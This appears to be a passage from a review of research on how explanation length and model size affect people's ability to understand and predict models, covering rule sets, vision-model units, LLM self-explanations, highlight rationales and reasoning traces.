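In another experiment, people compared rules about films after learning how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. They favoured rules with a higher success rate (τ = 0.24), but the number of films made no clear difference (τ = −0.08, p = 0.361). In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 52% of 995 films and the longer one for 53% of 55 films. A one-point difference means very little when one rule covers only 55 films. Longer rules often fit a small group of cases closely, so readers who neglect sample size will tend to favour them.

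The researchers also suspected that people trust rules containing things they recognise. They used the prominence of Wikipedia articles about the conditions as a rough measure of familiarity, but found no significant link between this measure and how plausible people found the rules.

### Preference and ability

These preferences do not contradict the simulation experiments. A person can find the five-condition mushroom rule more convincing and still take longer to apply it. Studies of the same formats can reach opposite results depending on what they measure. Students in the 2011 survey judged some larger trees and rule sets more understandable. But Fürnkranz and colleagues report that in an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues that same year, participants answered less accurately, less confidently and more slowly with larger models.

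A short description can be harder to follow than a long one if it takes a lot of work to apply. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which a driver must take every left turn that does not lead onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. The instruction might replace a whole page of directions, but the driver would have to check for prime numbers and remember presidents at every junction. A longer list of named turns would be easier to follow.

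Even objective tests of understanding can give different results. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested how well people understood a system that makes recommendations to groups. Given a text explanation, a graph or no explanation, participants simulated the system, answered counterfactual questions and looked for errors. Counterfactual questions took almost two minutes on average, about twice as long as simulation, and people answered them less accurately. They did best at detecting errors, but those questions had only two possible answers, while the others had at least four.

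A correct mental model of a system usually helps people predict its behaviour. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants whose mental model completely matched the algorithm's objective predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy, and those with a close match reached 90%. But 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of the behaviour correctly even though their mental model had little or no match with the objective.

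Most people in that study had more trouble working out what the algorithm was doing than applying the idea once they had it. In the experiments with visible regressions, rules and trees, participants saw the whole calculation, so they largely didn't have to work out what the model was doing, and extra length could only add to their work. People who have to infer how a system behaves, however, may need the extra information to get started.

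## Explanations of models too large to step through

Slack and colleagues' participants worked through small neural networks by hand, but many networks are far too large for that. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, has 6.8 million parameters. If each took ten seconds, as in the earlier regression example, a person would need more than two years without a break to use every parameter once. Working through a single image would take even longer, because the network uses most of its parameters many times.

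When a model is too large to step through, people can only work from an explanation that leaves out most of the calculation. A larger regression or rule set usually gave people more to read, but the size of a partial explanation can vary independently of the size of the model.

| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Small model** | The apartment regression's two coefficients and fixed amount | A list of that regression's prices for every combination of bathrooms and square footage |
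| **Large model** | One sentence in which a language model justifies its answer | Several pages of a language model's step-by-step reasoning |

A one-sentence justification takes seconds to read, however large the model. People may still predict the model's next answer badly, because the sentence leaves out so much. Some experiments vary either the model or the explanation while keeping the other the same.

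### Predicting what activates part of a vision model

A neural network that classifies images contains thousands of units, components that respond more strongly to some images than to others. One unit might respond to striped fur. There were two reasons to expect larger networks to have more understandable units. A network with more units has less need to use one unit for several unrelated things. Networks trained on more images also make decisions more like people's, which might mean they rely on features people recognise.

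Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could predict which images activate individual units in nine networks of 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. For each question, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would get 50% right. The researchers tested 84 units from each network, with about 30 people per unit.

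When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. They did no better on any network than on GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest. Training on 400 million images instead of about a million did not help either. People saw the same number of examples whatever the size of the network, so a longer explanation can't have cancelled out a benefit of scale. But the networks also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count.

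The 80% figure overstates how well people could predict a unit. To make the choice easy, the researchers chose the new images from those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When they used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, accuracy fell sharply. With computer-generated examples instead of photographs, it fell almost to chance.

Predicting one unit is only a small part of simulating a network. GoogLeNet has about seven thousand units, and a person would need to know how they combine to produce the output.

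### Vision models since 2023

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that picks which new image looks more like the strongly activating examples. The program's average scores for the earlier networks had a correlation of 0.98 with people's. It also identified units that 236 new participants then found especially easy or hard.

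The researchers used the program to score 835 networks, and estimated that doing this with human participants would have cost more than a billion dollars. GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5), though accuracy is not the same as size. Layers with more units, relative to the rest of their network, tended to score higher, which fits the idea that having more units lets each one specialise. Making a network larger might therefore make its units easier or harder to understand, depending on where the extra parameters go. The scores are mostly predictions of how people would do, since people have answered questions about very few of the 835 networks.

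Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on the ResNet-50 network and 53.6% on the ViT-B/32 network. They could beat chance by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples.

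In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so the larger network now ranks higher; ViT-B/32 has more than three times as many parameters. Two networks of different designs are poor evidence that scale helps, but the small differences in the 2023 results are clearly unreliable.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed a test that had no second image for participants to rule out. They extracted features, which are patterns of activity across many units, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Participants saw images that activated a feature, with heat maps showing where, and then clicked where they expected to find it in a new image. On a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as chance, participants scored 80.3 for the smaller of two networks trained on labelled images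 and 86 for the larger, which had about four times as many parameters.

This is a hint that scale can help, but it comes from one pair of networks. The researchers also extracted twice as many features from the larger network, which may have made each feature more specific. In a separate task, people described features in words, and their descriptions matched the images about equally well for both networks.

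How a network was trained seems to matter at least as much as its size. Four general-purpose networks about the same size as the larger one scored only 71 to 79.7. The highest-scoring networks tended to have features confined to a small part of the image, though six networks are too few to establish the cause. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score.

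The largest network in the 2023 study had 89 million parameters, and Colin and colleagues used networks of roughly that size or smaller. Language models can have thousands of times as many parameters, so these results provide little evidence on whether language models' internal features get easier or harder to predict as the models grow.

### A language model's explanation of its own answer

Language models can explain their answers in words, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached the answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested whether such explanations still help people by asking 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions.

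In the first phase, volunteers saw a starter question, GPT-4's answer to it and a follow-up question. They guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a reason. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. The study used 50 starter questions with seven follow-ups each.

One starter question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, and its explanation of about a hundred words mentioned that the shapes and weights differ and that bowling would probably damage the Oscars. The follow-up was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if modified to match their size, shape and weight. This change removes the first objection but not the second, so a volunteer could use the explanation to justify either guess.

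Explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 but accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. If each follow-up received one guess per phase, the accuracy gain is about seven more correct guesses out of 350, which could easily be due to chance. Volunteers also saw the starter questions again in the second phase, and no comparison group saw them again without explanations.

The kind of follow-up affected accuracy much more than the explanation did. When the follow-up added relevant facts to the original question, the explanation raised accuracy from 76% to 82%. When the follow-up changed an assumption, as in the bowling example, the explanation raised accuracy only from 36% to 40%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

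Hong and Roth did not vary the length of the explanations, but the volunteers' comments suggest that their content mattered. Volunteers did well when the explanation included a criterion that also settled the follow-up. They were often unsure when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation left out. Some switched from a right guess to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. A longer explanation has more room for both useful criteria and irrelevant details.

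### How much of a text to highlight

Another way to explain a language model's decision is to highlight the words it relied on. Developers have often favoured the shortest highlights that still produce the same output, assuming that people find shorter ones easier to understand.

In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption with 100 film reviews. They trained a system to classify each review as positive or negative from a chosen share of its words, between 10% and 50%. Online workers saw only those words and guessed the label. For comparison, workers also saw equally long random selections from the same reviews. None of the 110 workers saw the same review twice, so they couldn't piece it together from several versions.

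The table gives the workers' F1 scores for negative reviews. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when workers miss negative reviews or call positive ones negative.

| Share of words shown | Words the system selected | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | +0.03 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | +0.09 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | +0.08 |

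When the selection was limited to 10% of the words, the system's choices were no better than random ones. Accuracy across all reviews was 61% with the system's words and 63% with random words. A very short selection can drop the context that gives a word its meaning. In one of the researchers' examples, the selection includes "life-affirming" but leaves out the "not" before it.

Scores also rose with random words, so some of the improvement at greater lengths came from reading more of the review. With this effect removed (last column), the advantage of well-chosen words grew up to about 30% of the text and then levelled off. Shen and colleagues estimate that people have enough information at around 40% of the text, while most earlier systems for the same reviews highlighted 10% to 30%.

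The experiment did not fully separate predicting the system's answer from judging the review. The researchers used only reviews that the system had classified correctly, so a worker who recognised the reviewer's opinion would always match the system. Reviews that the system misclassified would have been a harder test, and highlighting more of their text might have led people away from the system's answer. The researchers also trained a separate model for each explanation length, so the model changed along with the explanation. The results come from one system and one kind of text. In a long legal document, highlighting 40% of the text might be far more than readers need.

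Highlights don't always help, even with a simple type of model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and watch how a model's predictions and explanations changed. They then predicted its outputs on new texts only slightly better than chance, and no better with explanations than without. This held even for a linear model, which can have a weight for every word in its vocabulary, far more than the apartment regression's two coefficients.

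### Long reasoning and tests without people

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and these traces can be very long. Two recent user studies compared full traces with summaries. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) showed people physics, chemistry and mathematics problems with an AI system's answers. Each answer appeared alone, with the full trace or with a summary of the trace. Half the answers were wrong, and the study measured how much people trusted the right and wrong answers. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) measured how interpretable people found different traces, including summaries of under 100 words.

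Neither study tested whether people could predict the model's answer to a new question, so it is still unknown how a trace's length affects people's ability to simulate the model. Experimenters could test this by showing people the same trace at several lengths and asking the same follow-up questions each time.

Hong and Roth came closest to such a test, but they used other language models as judges instead of people. The judges predicted a model's answers from either step-by-step reasoning or a justification written after the answer. On average, step-by-step reasoning raised a weaker judge's accuracy by 30.2 percentage points, and justifications raised it by 31.5. For a stronger judge, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. Showing the reasoning steps therefore gave no advantage over justifications, although the two formats differ in more than length.

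These gains are much larger than the two points for people, partly because of the scoring. The automated judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. In one condition, step-by-step explanations raised the weaker judge's overall accuracy from 47.6% to 80.7%, mostly because it guessed more often. It guessed on 91.4% of questions, up from 56.6%, while its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. The judges were also a poor substitute for individual people, matching their yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

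In September 2026, Poché and colleagues showed that language models can score well as simulators by solving the original task themselves, with little help from the explanation. The models' scores are therefore not conclusive evidence of what helps people.

For some larger explanations, the only evidence on simulation comes from automated tests. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes highlights that score pairs of words instead of single words, such as a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence for it. A 30-word text has 30 single-word scores, but a full table of pairs has 900. The thesis tested these highlights with automated simulators, and people may find 900 scores much harder to use.

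People and models can respond differently to the size of an explanation. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) compared three explanation methods by masking parts of images, with masks of several sizes. People's performance on the masked images differed clearly between methods, but a model's accuracy on the same images showed no clear ranking. In some cases, the model was most accurate with the method that had helped people least.
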